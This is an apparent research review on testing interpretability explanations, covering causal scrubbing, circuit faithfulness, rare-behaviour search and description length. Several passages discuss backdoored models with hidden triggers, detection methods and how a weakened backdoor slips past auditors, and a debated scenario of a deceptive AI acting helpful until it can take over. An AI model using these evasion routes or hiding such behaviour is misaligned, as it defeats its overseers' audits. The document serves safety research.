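A more established way to test a proposed mechanism is to copy activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain neurons record whether the topic is sensitive, and that later layers combine this with the wording to decide whether to refuse. An interchange intervention tests the claim as follows:

1. Choose a base prompt, such as a blunt request about gardening. The model complies.
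2. Choose a source prompt, such as a polite request about explosives. The model complies with this too.
3. Run the source prompt and save the activations of the chosen neurons.
4. Run the base prompt again, but replace those neurons' activations with the saved ones.
5. Compare the result with the proposed mechanism, which now has a sensitive topic and blunt wording and therefore predicts a refusal.

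A refusal would be good evidence, because the model refuses neither prompt on its own. The researcher repeats this with many pairs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of pairs in which the network does what the mechanism predicts. If half of the prompts are sensitive and half are blunt, the mechanism predicts a refusal for only a quarter of the pairs. A network that never refused after a swap would then score 75%, so this measure needs a floor as well. To get an explained share instead, the researcher could predict the log-odds after each swap and calculate the R².

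The test can fail even when the network always gives the right answer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is correct on all four possible inputs. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two proposed internal variables, there are 32 swaps. The network gives the wrong result on six of them, so it scores 81.25%. An explanation covering only its inputs and outputs would have scored 100%.

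Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers may first look for a transformation of the activations that collects it in one place. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the test is worthless if there is no limit on how complicated this transformation can be. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can then match any algorithm. It also reports 100% accuracy on the test for language models with random weights, using the task of indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

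Most researchers allow only linear transformations, which avoids this result but assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow. A reasonable precaution is to report the type of transformation and run the same search on a random network.

*PLOT* (2026) points out that a good score applies only to the pairs the researcher tested. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) adds that a single average doesn't show where the mechanism fails, and looks for groups of inputs on which the mechanism always holds.

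### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a related test that puts a whole hypothesis under pressure at once. The hypothesis has to specify what each important part of the network computes and where it gets its information. The test then works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a random input.
2. If a part supposedly computes some quantity, replace its activation with one from another random input that has the same value of that quantity.
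3. If a part supposedly doesn't matter, use its activation from any random input.
4. Do the same for the parts that feed into each important part, and so on back to the input.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and measure the network's loss.

If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should make no difference. The score is the percentage of performance recovered, where 100% is the original network's loss. For a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, 0% was the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers.

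The bracket hypothesis began with three attention heads. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The score was 88% when the hypothesis also specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it specified this only for the third head, and 72% when it specified this for all three.

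The score fell as the explanation became more detailed, which is the reverse of what the criterion expects. Each extra claim permits more replacements, so the hypothesis can be wrong in more ways. The score can rise if finer levels add pathways instead of restrictions. On induction, where a model predicts that an earlier sequence will repeat, the simplest hypothesis recovered 35% of the performance. The score rose to 86% after the team let information flow through several more pathways. The simple hypothesis would fail as a coarse level because it recovered less than half of the performance.

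Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that shouldn't affect the result, while interchange interventions also test whether a swap changes the output in the predicted way. Geiger (2025) describes both, along with circuit analysis and SAEs, in a shared mathematical framework called causal abstraction.

A wrong explanation can pass both tests. If two features nearly always occur together, causal scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. Leaving out parts of the network that suppress a behaviour can also make an incomplete hypothesis look better than it is. A few months after publication, a member of the team commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that it was still the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, and that the poor scores helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability.

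### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers usually test a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it preserves the model's outputs when they replace everything outside the circuit. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether a higher score reliably identifies the better of two circuits of the same size. They compared two measures:

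| | Faithfulness | Held-out behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | The probabilities of all the possible outputs, using KL divergence | Usually just the top answer |
| Prompts | 100 validation prompts | 100 different prompts |
| Replacement for the rest of the network | Activations from other prompts, average activations or zeros | Always activations from other prompts |

They applied four automated methods for finding circuits to four tasks in pretrained language models. Even when both measures used activations from other prompts, faithfulness often preferred the circuit with worse held-out behaviour:

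| Method | Pairs ranked the wrong way round | Average loss in held-out behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses are small. The team ran each of the 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so a loss of one point is about three answers out of 300. Some of the reversals could be sampling error. Others could be real differences between the measures, because a circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely overall while getting a few near-ties wrong.

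The evidence is stronger for other kinds of replacement. When activations were replaced with zeros, faithfulness was wrong on 38–44% of the pairs, and the average loss for Edge-SP was 11.8 points. Geng and colleagues also made alternatives by editing known circuits. On a task about comparing years, the error rate for these was 4.4% when the replacement activations came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros, with an average loss of over 25 points in the latter case.

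The likely reason is that replacing the rest of the network changes the circuit's inputs, which Geng and colleagues call context distortion. To test this, they chose 100 pairs whose faithfulness rankings were wrong on both sets of prompts. Restoring some of the model's original signals outside the circuits corrected 96 of the rankings. The search had many chances to succeed because it could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, but a correction counted only if it also worked on the held-out prompts.

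A circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how well the circuit works when the activations around it are unusual. Anyone using faithfulness to score a level should try more than one way of replacing those activations, and shouldn't read much into a difference between two circuits if their ranking depends on the replacement used.

A circuit can also score well by being good at the task instead of reproducing the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested a well-known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Its faithfulness was 0.956 when they replaced the rest of the network with average activations. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The model is wrong on fewer than 1% of prompts, so these disagreements hardly affect the average.

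Model errors are often close calls that a small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the errors with correct answers that were equally close. Some of the gaps on science questions then disappeared, but the gap on indirect objects remained. They next expanded the circuit with attention heads at selected positions in the text. On new prompts, this raised the circuit's agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 points. The original circuit had evidently left out some causes of the model's mistakes.

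### Prompts of a new kind

A level that has the wrong mechanism may predict well until the mix of prompts changes. One example is the model that refuses only blunt requests on sensitive topics. If 90% of the prompts are blunt, the best topic rule predicts log-odds of −4 for harmless topics and +3.2 for sensitive ones, and explains 81.8% of the variance. If only 10% are blunt, the same predictions have an average squared error of 23.4 while the variance is 3.04, so the explained share falls to −668%. A random held-out set from the original prompts wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it would also have been about 90% blunt.

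In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a similar failure in real networks. They trained small transformers to predict the closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket. They simplified the part of the network that decides which earlier bracket to attend to by keeping only the few directions that best captured its activations. With as few as four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often made different predictions.

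The kept directions seemed to record coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. That was enough for familiar strings, but the original model used finer details to handle new ones. Those details could account for little variance, as the hard feature did in Lampinen's other experiments. A level with a tiny increment on familiar prompts might therefore matter most on new ones.

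A simplified network can also outperform the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the network attend to a single bracket at each step, it did slightly better on very deeply nested strings, so someone relying on that simplification would have overestimated the original model.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with transformers trained on Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on other programming languages, though not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. They suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but the simplification would still tend to miss features with little variance.

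These were small models, and the closest later evidence concerns circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task can have low faithfulness on another. If the original prompts involve several mechanisms, a search can also merge the mechanisms into one circuit that scores well. Researchers should therefore score each level both on the prompts used to develop it and on at least one set that differs from them in a planned way, and report the scores separately.

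A close imitation can miss what makes a network useful even on familiar data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear imitation accounted for 92% of the variance in those predictions:

| Model | R² for the true costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the true costs | 0.78 |
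| Linear imitation of the network | 0.67 |

The network beat an ordinary linear model by 9 percentage points, and the imitation reproduced none of that advantage. The imitation's score is surprisingly low. If both linear models were the best possible fits to the same data, a simple linear correction would raise the network's R² to 0.98. Some of the gap probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted the models.

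An explanation of a network should reproduce its mistakes, so a low score for predicting the true costs doesn't make the imitation a bad explanation of the network's outputs. But the imitation would be a bad explanation of why the network beats a linear model. In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, leaving out the areas with the highest and lowest incomes. The imitation's R² for the network's predictions was about 0.65 both on familiar areas and on the highest-income ones. The network predicted prices much better than its imitation on familiar areas, but worse on the highest-income areas. The imitation's R² for the network's predictions therefore didn't show that the network had become less accurate.

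## Searching the remainder for rare and serious behaviour

A level can be badly wrong about a few prompts and lose almost none of its explained share. Suppose the model in the refusal example has a hidden trigger, a phrase that appears in one prompt in a thousand and lowers the log-odds of refusal by 8. Without the trigger, the model refuses a request with log-odds of +3 95% of the time. Adding the trigger lowers the log-odds to −5, and the model then refuses the request less than 1% of the time.

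To find the variance this adds, let p be the fraction of prompts that contain the trigger and d the size of the shift. The average shift over all prompts is pd. Prompts with the trigger differ from that average by (1 − p)d, and the others differ by pd, so the variance is

p × (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) × p²d² = p(1 − p)d².

With p = 0.001 and d = 8, the variance due to the trigger is 0.064. If the trigger is independent of topic, wording and details, the total variance rises from 10.25 to 10.31, and the trigger's share is 0.6%, about a quarter of the share due to small details such as punctuation. If the researcher measured probabilities instead of log-odds, the trigger's share would be only about 0.2%.

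An explanation that covers everything except the trigger therefore scores 99.4%. On a random set of 1,000 prompts, it has a 37% chance of scoring 100%, because that is the chance that none of the prompts contain the trigger. A trigger this rare would have to move the log-odds by 95 to account for as much variance as topic does.

In ordinary traffic, the trigger might do little damage, since the model already complies with 5% of such requests. But someone who learns the phrase can put it in every request. Wu and Hilton (2024) similarly argue in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that rare outputs are worth studying because a change in the inputs can make the worst case much more likely.

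### Explained loss and a deceptive model

Vojtech Kovarik made a more general version of this objection in a forum post. He imagined a misaligned superintelligence that acts as a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to take over the world. The explanation "It behaves like a helpful assistant" would account for 100% of the loss in testing, but using the system would still be fatal. A high percentage would help only if it were measured on the inputs that matter, and nobody can tell in advance which those are. He said the objection does not apply when people run the explanation in place of the system.

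Commenters replied that the percentage was never meant to detect a takeover directly. Researchers hope that a good explanation of the model's internals would include the part that checks whether a takeover is possible. They could also use an explanation as an alarm that goes off when the model does something the explanation doesn't cover.

The boldest reply was that anyone with a good enough explanation would probably understand almost everything interesting that training put into the model. The explanation would have to be one that people can understand, account for 99.9% of the loss on the training distribution, and pass a test such as causal scrubbing. In typical stories about deceptive AI, the system thinks about deception on a fairly large fraction of inputs, so an explanation this complete would have to describe that thinking. The reply allowed that the crucial part might be in the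 missing 0.1%, or might have entered the model some other way, such as through a planted backdoor (a hidden behaviour with a trigger). Kovarik narrowed his claim to say that the percentage isn't enough for guarantees, and accepted that it can track progress in research.

His example works because the explanation describes only the system's outputs. A validated account of the computation would be much harder to produce and much more informative. But the reply depends on the deceptive reasoning affecting ordinary outputs. Suppose one component checks whether a takeover is possible, and the result is "no" on every test prompt. The component then contributes nothing to the variance or the loss. A hypothesis that ignores it would also pass causal scrubbing, because replacing the component's activation with one from another test prompt replaces one "no" with another. The reply is more convincing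 if the model's good behaviour results from reasoning that such behaviour will keep it in use. That reasoning would then help produce the ordinary answers, so an explanation couldn't leave it out.

The two exceptions are also large. In the refusal example, a trigger that lowers the log-odds by 8 fits inside the missing 0.1% if it appears in fewer than about one prompt in 6,200. An attacker would normally choose a much rarer trigger. Microsoft, which has built a scanner for backdoors, notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions.

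### Small shares that add up

A small share of the variance can matter even without a rare trigger, because some influences have a tiny effect on each event but a large one over many events. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) calculated how much of the variance in whether a major-league baseball player gets a hit comes from differences in skill between batters. He assumed that their true batting averages (the fraction of attempts that produce a hit) have a mean of .270 and a standard deviation of .025. The variance between batters is then .025², or .000625, and the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of .270 is .270 × .730, or .197, so skill explains about a third of 1% of the variance.

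Abelson asked psychologists and graduate students at Yale to guess the figure, and the median of their 61 guesses was 25%. Skill explains only 1.3% of the variance even between a .320 batter and a .220 batter, although the better player gets almost 50% more hits.

Skill matters in baseball because its effects accumulate while luck averages out. On Abelson's figures, skill would account for 24% of the variance in batters' averages over 100 attempts and 61% over 500. He concluded that researchers shouldn't dismiss a tiny share of variance if they are confident it isn't zero and the effect can build up.

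The same could happen with an AI agent that takes many actions. Suppose an instruction is present half the time and doubles the chance that a step is destructive, from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The instruction explains less than 0.002% of the variance in whether a step is destructive. But over 10,000 steps, it raises the chance of at least one destructive step from 63% to 86%.

In an unpublished reply to Abelson, the biostatistician James Hanley attributed much of the paradox to the yes-or-no outcome, which is hard to predict even for someone who knows the exact probability. In the baseball example, at most about 0.3% of the variance can be explained, and skill explains all of it. Scoring a model's probabilities avoids the difficulty of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, but it doesn't help with the refusal trigger, whose share of the variance is small even when researchers measure the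 log-odds perfectly.

### Inspecting what is left

Since the size of the remainder doesn't show whether it is harmless, researchers have to look inside it. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Test the remainder for structure, by checking whether anything known about the prompts predicts the errors.
2. Read the prompts with the largest errors.
3. Recalculate the score with more weight on errors that could do serious harm.
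4. Sample suspect kinds of prompt more heavily, and correct for having done so.
5. Report the worst case beside the average.

Work on SAEs shows why the first step is worthwhile. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the SAEs' error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length, so the errors were far from random. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs only on clinical text and found that their errors were smaller and less linearly predictable than those of general-purpose SAEs. Some of the general-purpose SAEs' remainder was apparently made up of ordinary features that a more specialised SAE could have included.

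Tests for structure are best at finding common patterns. A phrase in one prompt in a thousand would hardly affect them, especially if nobody had recorded which prompts contain it. Sorting the prompts by error is more likely to find the trigger, and it works better as the explanation improves:

| Levels in place | Remainder | Trigger's share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.31 | 0.6% |
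| Topic | 1.31 | 4.9% |
| Topic and wording | 0.31 | 20% |
| Topic, wording and details | 0.06 | 100% |

In a sample of 10,000 prompts, about ten would contain the trigger. Once the explanation accounts for topic and wording, those ten would have errors of around 8, compared with 0.5 for all the others, so they would be at the top of the list. Each level that accounts for ordinary variation makes the strange prompts easier to see, which is a good argument for the criterion. Real measurements would be noisier, and the prompts would still have to include the trigger or something like it.

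### Searches for planted behaviour

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried something close to this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts were very unlikely to include the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the clean model should learn only the suspect model's ordinary behaviour. They then ranked 518 groups of test prompts by how much the two models' activations differed.

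One suspect model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A group of prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without expressing an obsession ranked first. This is useful because an auditor is more likely to have prompts near a trigger than the trigger itself. In all eight models with backdoors, related groups ranked well above chance, and prompts with the actual trigger stood out sharply. However, the team had added a few groups by hand that were close to the triggers.

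The method was much weaker at finding political censorship in two Chinese models, and for DeepSeek-7B no relevant group reached the top ten. It also has little information to use when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no other text is close to it in meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that finding nothing doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

They also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to evade detection, and concluded that this can't be done without weakening the backdoor. That is true of their results, but a weakened backdoor can still be dangerous. In one version, it worked on 48% of the prompts meant to trigger it. The Harry Potter group fell to 31st place in that version, so an auditor who read only the top 20 groups would have missed it.

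Microsoft's scanner tries to reconstruct triggers from poisoned training examples that a model has memorised. According to AI News, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. AI News also reports that the scanner is designed for fixed triggers and may struggle with ones that depend on context.

Finding evidence is also easier than recognising what it means. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours across 56 versions of a Llama model and trained the models not to confess to them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at its planted behaviour, and the team counted a success if any guess was right.

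| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Best tool, in which a helper model writes many texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| Hardest group of models, averaged over tools | 22.2% |

Tools that read activations did worse than the best prompting tools. SAEs gave little benefit overall, though in one group of models the agent identified opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them, compared with 1 of 16 without. In another case, the SAE showed features related to the input format of programming contests. This was a good clue to the planted behaviour, which was writing code that only passes the given tests, but the agent asked generic questions and did not find the behaviour.

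The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger agent would probably do better. Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, also appeared in ordinary replies, so the success rates might have been lower if every behaviour had been rare.

### Weighting errors by severity

A researcher who cares more about some errors than others can multiply each squared error by a weight before averaging, and do the same with the squared distances from the (weighted) mean. The table shows what happens to the explanation that omits the trigger, refitted each time, as the weight on prompts with the trigger increases:

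| Weight on a prompt with the trigger | Explained share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% |
| 10 | 94.2% |
| 100 | 65.9% |
| 1,000 | 39.0% |

One objection to this weighting is that it makes the score depend on the analyst's guesses. The explanation passes the criterion with a weight of 100 and fails with a weight of 1,000, and the data don't show which weight is right. In practice, the analyst also wouldn't know about the trigger, so the extra weight would go to errors on topics that already seemed dangerous, and a trigger on an innocent topic would get none.

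Evidence from OpenAI supports the objection. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had unreleased models continue a representative sample of real conversations, and used the replies to predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. They compared these predictions with ones based on difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. In 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions based on the representative sample got the direction right 12 times, and those based on the difficult prompts 7 times. Prompts chosen because they seem dangerous can evidently be a poor guide to how models behave in normal use.

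Representative samples can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure in one conversation in 10 million would probably not appear in a sample of a million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore describes its method as a complement to targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

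Severity weights are still worth using, because equal weights are also a judgement about what matters. Researchers should base them on the harm an error could do, fix them before seeing the results, and publish the unweighted share as well. A table with several weights, like the one above, lets readers apply their own.

### Oversampling without bias

A researcher can sample suspect prompts more heavily without biasing the result if each one counts for less. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, and a filter flags 1% of prompts as suspect, including every prompt with the trigger. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would include about one with the trigger. If the researcher takes half of the sample from the flagged prompts instead, about 50 will contain it. Flagged prompts are then 50 times as common in the sample as among all prompts, so each counts as one-fiftieth of a prompt, which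 gives the correct rate of one in 1,000.

A bad guess makes this estimate less reliable, but the estimate is still right on average as long as every prompt has some chance of selection. If the filter caught only half of the prompts with the trigger, about three-quarters of samples would contain none of the prompts it missed, and the estimate would be around half the true rate. The remaining samples would give estimates that were much too high. A researcher with only one sample would probably underestimate the risk.

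In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply this method, called importance sampling, to a model's answers. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This needed 10–20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

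Their results also show how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. When the team took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Harmless-looking changes of wording also mattered. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%.

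For even rarer events, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains a modified copy of the model to produce the event more often. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. That figure comes from models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and from easily checked events, which depended on particular tokens appearing in the output. On GPT-2, the estimates for the rarest events could still be wrong by a factor of about 16. If training raises the probability of only some of the ways an event can happen, the others rarely appear in the samples but get enormous weights when they do, which makes the estimate unstable.

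Another approach is to estimate the probability of a severe behaviour in stages. If one prompt in ten passes a first threshold of severity, one in ten of those passes a second, and one in ten of those passes a third, then one in 1,000 passes all three. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. They generated the prompts artificially and caution that the probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating rates in deployment.

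All of these estimators need someone to specify the behaviour first. They can measure how often a known failure occurs, but finding an unknown one still requires inspecting the remainder.

### Reporting the worst case beside the average

An average can hide several kinds of risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish three, all based on the probability that a particular query produces the behaviour:

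- **Worst-query risk** is the highest such probability among all the queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the fraction of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when each is sent once.

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can be very different. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the worst-query risk is one in a million and no query exceeds a threshold of 1%, but the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer, is 63%.

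Jones and colleagues also extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities in a small set of queries to forecast the worst query in a large set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The forecasts assume that the later queries are of the same kind as the tested ones, so they would miss a trigger that only an attacker would type.

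A report on a series of levels should therefore give the largest error next to each explained share. In the refusal example, the explanation without the trigger would have an explained share of 99.4% and a largest error of 8 units of log-odds. The report should also give the number of prompts searched, since a longer search tends to find larger errors. If a search of n random prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on how often they occur is about 3/n. Finding no failures in 3,000 random prompts would be good evidence that fewer than one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, but it would not protect against someone who already knows the trigger phrase.

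## Deciding whether the levels amount to understanding

A complete list of a model's weights, together with the program that runs them, predicts every answer the model will give. Its explained share is 100% and it passes every causal test, because it is the model. But nobody would learn why the model refuses a request by reading billions of numbers. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call it the strange paradox of the field that researchers know everything about a network at the lowest level, yet it isn't obvious how to turn that knowledge into an understanding of what the network does.

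In a less obvious case described by Bushnaq and colleagues, someone makes up a separate set of weights for each training example. Each set is switched on only for its own example, where it gives the right output. The result reproduces every output and uses one simple part at a time, but it is a lookup table that anyone could build without looking inside the network.

Either of these could be the finest level in a series and leave no variance unexplained. To rule them out, researchers have to penalize each level for its length.

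### AIC, BIC and description length

Statisticians have long charged models for their coefficients. Two common formulas are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of coefficients, n is the number of prompts, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the fitted explanation. Lower scores are better. Halving both formulas puts them in nats, the natural-log unit of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits). AIC then adds a penalty of 1 nat for each coefficient, and BIC adds ½ ln n nats.

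Minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, charges for the whole explanation. Imagine that a researcher wants to send a colleague the log-odds of refusal for a list of prompts that they both have. The researcher can send an explanation, followed by corrections to its predictions. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the total as

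length of explanation + length of data given the explanation.

The best explanation minimizes this total. According to *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), the second term is the log loss, so MDL adds a length penalty to a score researchers already use.

These charges stop people from fitting noise, but they are weak protection against useless detail. Take the full stop that shifts the log-odds of refusal by 0.05 either way. Once topic and wording are in place, its one coefficient shortens the corrections by 0.005 nats per prompt:

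| Prompts | Total saving (nats) | AIC charge | BIC charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1 | 4.6 |

As with the F test, any real effect passes if there are enough prompts, because the improvement in fit grows in proportion to the number of prompts while the penalty for complexity grows slowly or not at all.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, suggest a better approach, which is to fix how faithful an explanation has to be and then look for the shortest one that qualifies. Researchers can do this because they can run a network as often as they like, so they aren't working from a noisy sample of something unknown. For a series of levels, this would mean checking each level for a shorter explanation that is just as faithful. The list of weights would pass only as a last resort,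 if no short rule made the same predictions.

### What topic and wording save

To turn an explained share into a description length, we need to choose a code for the corrections. The usual choice is a Gaussian code, which is efficient when errors follow a bell curve. It takes ½ ln(error variance) nats per prompt, plus a constant that depends on how precisely the researcher records the numbers. Adding a level therefore saves

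½ ln(FVU before / FVU after).

| Level added | FVU before | FVU after | Increment | Saving per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 100% | 12.2% | 87.8% | 1.05 nats |
| Wording | 12.2% | 2.4% | 9.8% | 0.80 nats |

The topic level explains nine times as much additional variance as the wording level, but reduces description length by only 1.3 times as much. The reduction depends on the ratio between the fractions of variance unexplained (FVU) before and after a level is added, so a level that halves the unexplained variance shortens the description by 0.35 nats whether the FVU was 100% or 1%.

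If the measurements contain a little noise, with a variance of 0.01, including the small details saves 1.63 nats per prompt, which is more than topic saves. With no noise, the details would remove all of the remaining error, and the saving would depend only on how many decimal places the researcher recorded.

This supports putting the coarse level first. Topic and wording each need one coefficient, and someone who can afford only one of them should choose topic, because wording saves just 0.05 nats if it enters before topic. (Topic would then save 1.81.)

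The code length saved by each level doesn't support the requirement that the coarse level explain most of the variance. Suppose a coarse level explains 60% of the variance and a finer one explains another 39%. The coarse level meets the requirement, but it saves 0.46 nats while the finer level saves 1.84. The savings also depend on the choice of code. In the refusal example, the best possible code takes three bits to send one of the eight equally likely values. Topic, wording and details then save exactly one bit each, so no level counts for more than another.

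Variance and description length give different results because variance gives more weight to larger mistakes, while description length counts how much information it takes to correct the mistakes, whatever their size. An error of 3 units of log-odds usually does matter more than an error of 0.5, so researchers can reasonably keep the "more than half" rule as a requirement to get the large differences right first. But the 88% figure doesn't mean that someone who knows the topic knows 88% of what there is to know about refusals.

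### Measuring the length of an explanation

The length of the explanation is harder to calculate than the length of the corrections. Counting coefficients can miss most of that length, because a coefficient with enough decimal places can hold any amount of information. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* warns that even small weights can "smuggle" information in this way.

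Counting active features has a similar problem. Identifying an active feature takes log₂ C bits, where C is the size of the dictionary. That is 11 bits for a dictionary of 2,048 features and 16 bits for one of 65,536, and specifying how active the feature is takes more. An SAE with the larger dictionary therefore gives longer explanations even if the same number of features are active. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies this accounting to pieces of a network's weights and tries to minimise the total complexity of the pieces used on each input.

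Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, report that charging SAEs for description length instead of the number of active features solved three problems. It discouraged them from splitting features unnecessarily, gave a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary, and made the resulting explanation unique. (Ayonrinde co-wrote the work they are describing.)

They are most hopeful about compact proofs, a method that measures an explanation's length by the computation it takes. Researchers turn the explanation into a program that proves a lower limit on the model's accuracy. A good explanation gives a limit close to the true accuracy with little computation. Running the model on every possible input would give a perfect limit but take an enormous amount of computation, so the method penalises this approach, which is equivalent to explaining the model by listing its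 weights. Nobody yet knows how to get useful limits for much larger models.

None of these measures reflects how hard an explanation is for a person to follow. Gauderis and colleagues account for this separately, as the length of the translation from a network's parts into human concepts. Breaking the network into simpler parts shortens the overall explanation only if it saves more length elsewhere than it adds to the translation. They prove this from their definitions but don't put numbers on the translation's length, which depends on the reader. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the field lacks a principled general measure of how simple a part of a computation is.

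They do suggest a way to produce levels of different lengths, though they have not built it yet. Their current method classifies each piece of the weights as needed or not needed for a given input. They would like to rank the pieces by importance instead, so that one decomposition could give a short description using only the most important pieces, and progressively longer ones up to a complete account. These descriptions would form a nested series of the kind the criterion requires, each with a known length.

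### Mechanisms that add no variance

Penalising explanations for their length does not fix a deeper problem with the criterion. It credits a finer level only for what the coarse level missed, but often we want the finer level to explain why the coarse one works.

Suppose researchers find a detector inside the network that records whether a topic is sensitive. Later layers raise the log-odds of refusal by 3 if the topic is sensitive and lower them by 3 if it isn't. This is a real discovery about how the model works, but on ordinary prompts the detector makes the same predictions as the topic rule, so its increment is zero, while punctuation and other small details get 2.4%. A length penalty counts further against the detector, since its description is longer than the rule's.

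In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation, which cover the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Each level explains something different about the same behaviour, so a correct account of the algorithm may predict no output that the goal didn't already predict.

One reply is to score the levels on experiments as well as ordinary runs. Suppose that in half of the runs, researchers replace the detector's value with its value on a randomly chosen prompt, and that the model follows the detector. The explained shares would be:

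| Explanation | Ordinary runs only | Half the runs altered |
|---|---|---|
| Topic rule as stated | 87.8% | 0% |
| Topic rule, refitted | 87.8% | 22.0% |
| Detector | 87.8% | 87.8% |

The detector's increment is now at least 66 percentage points. But this figure depends on how many runs the researchers alter, and the topic rule gets less credit because it fails at something it was not meant to do.

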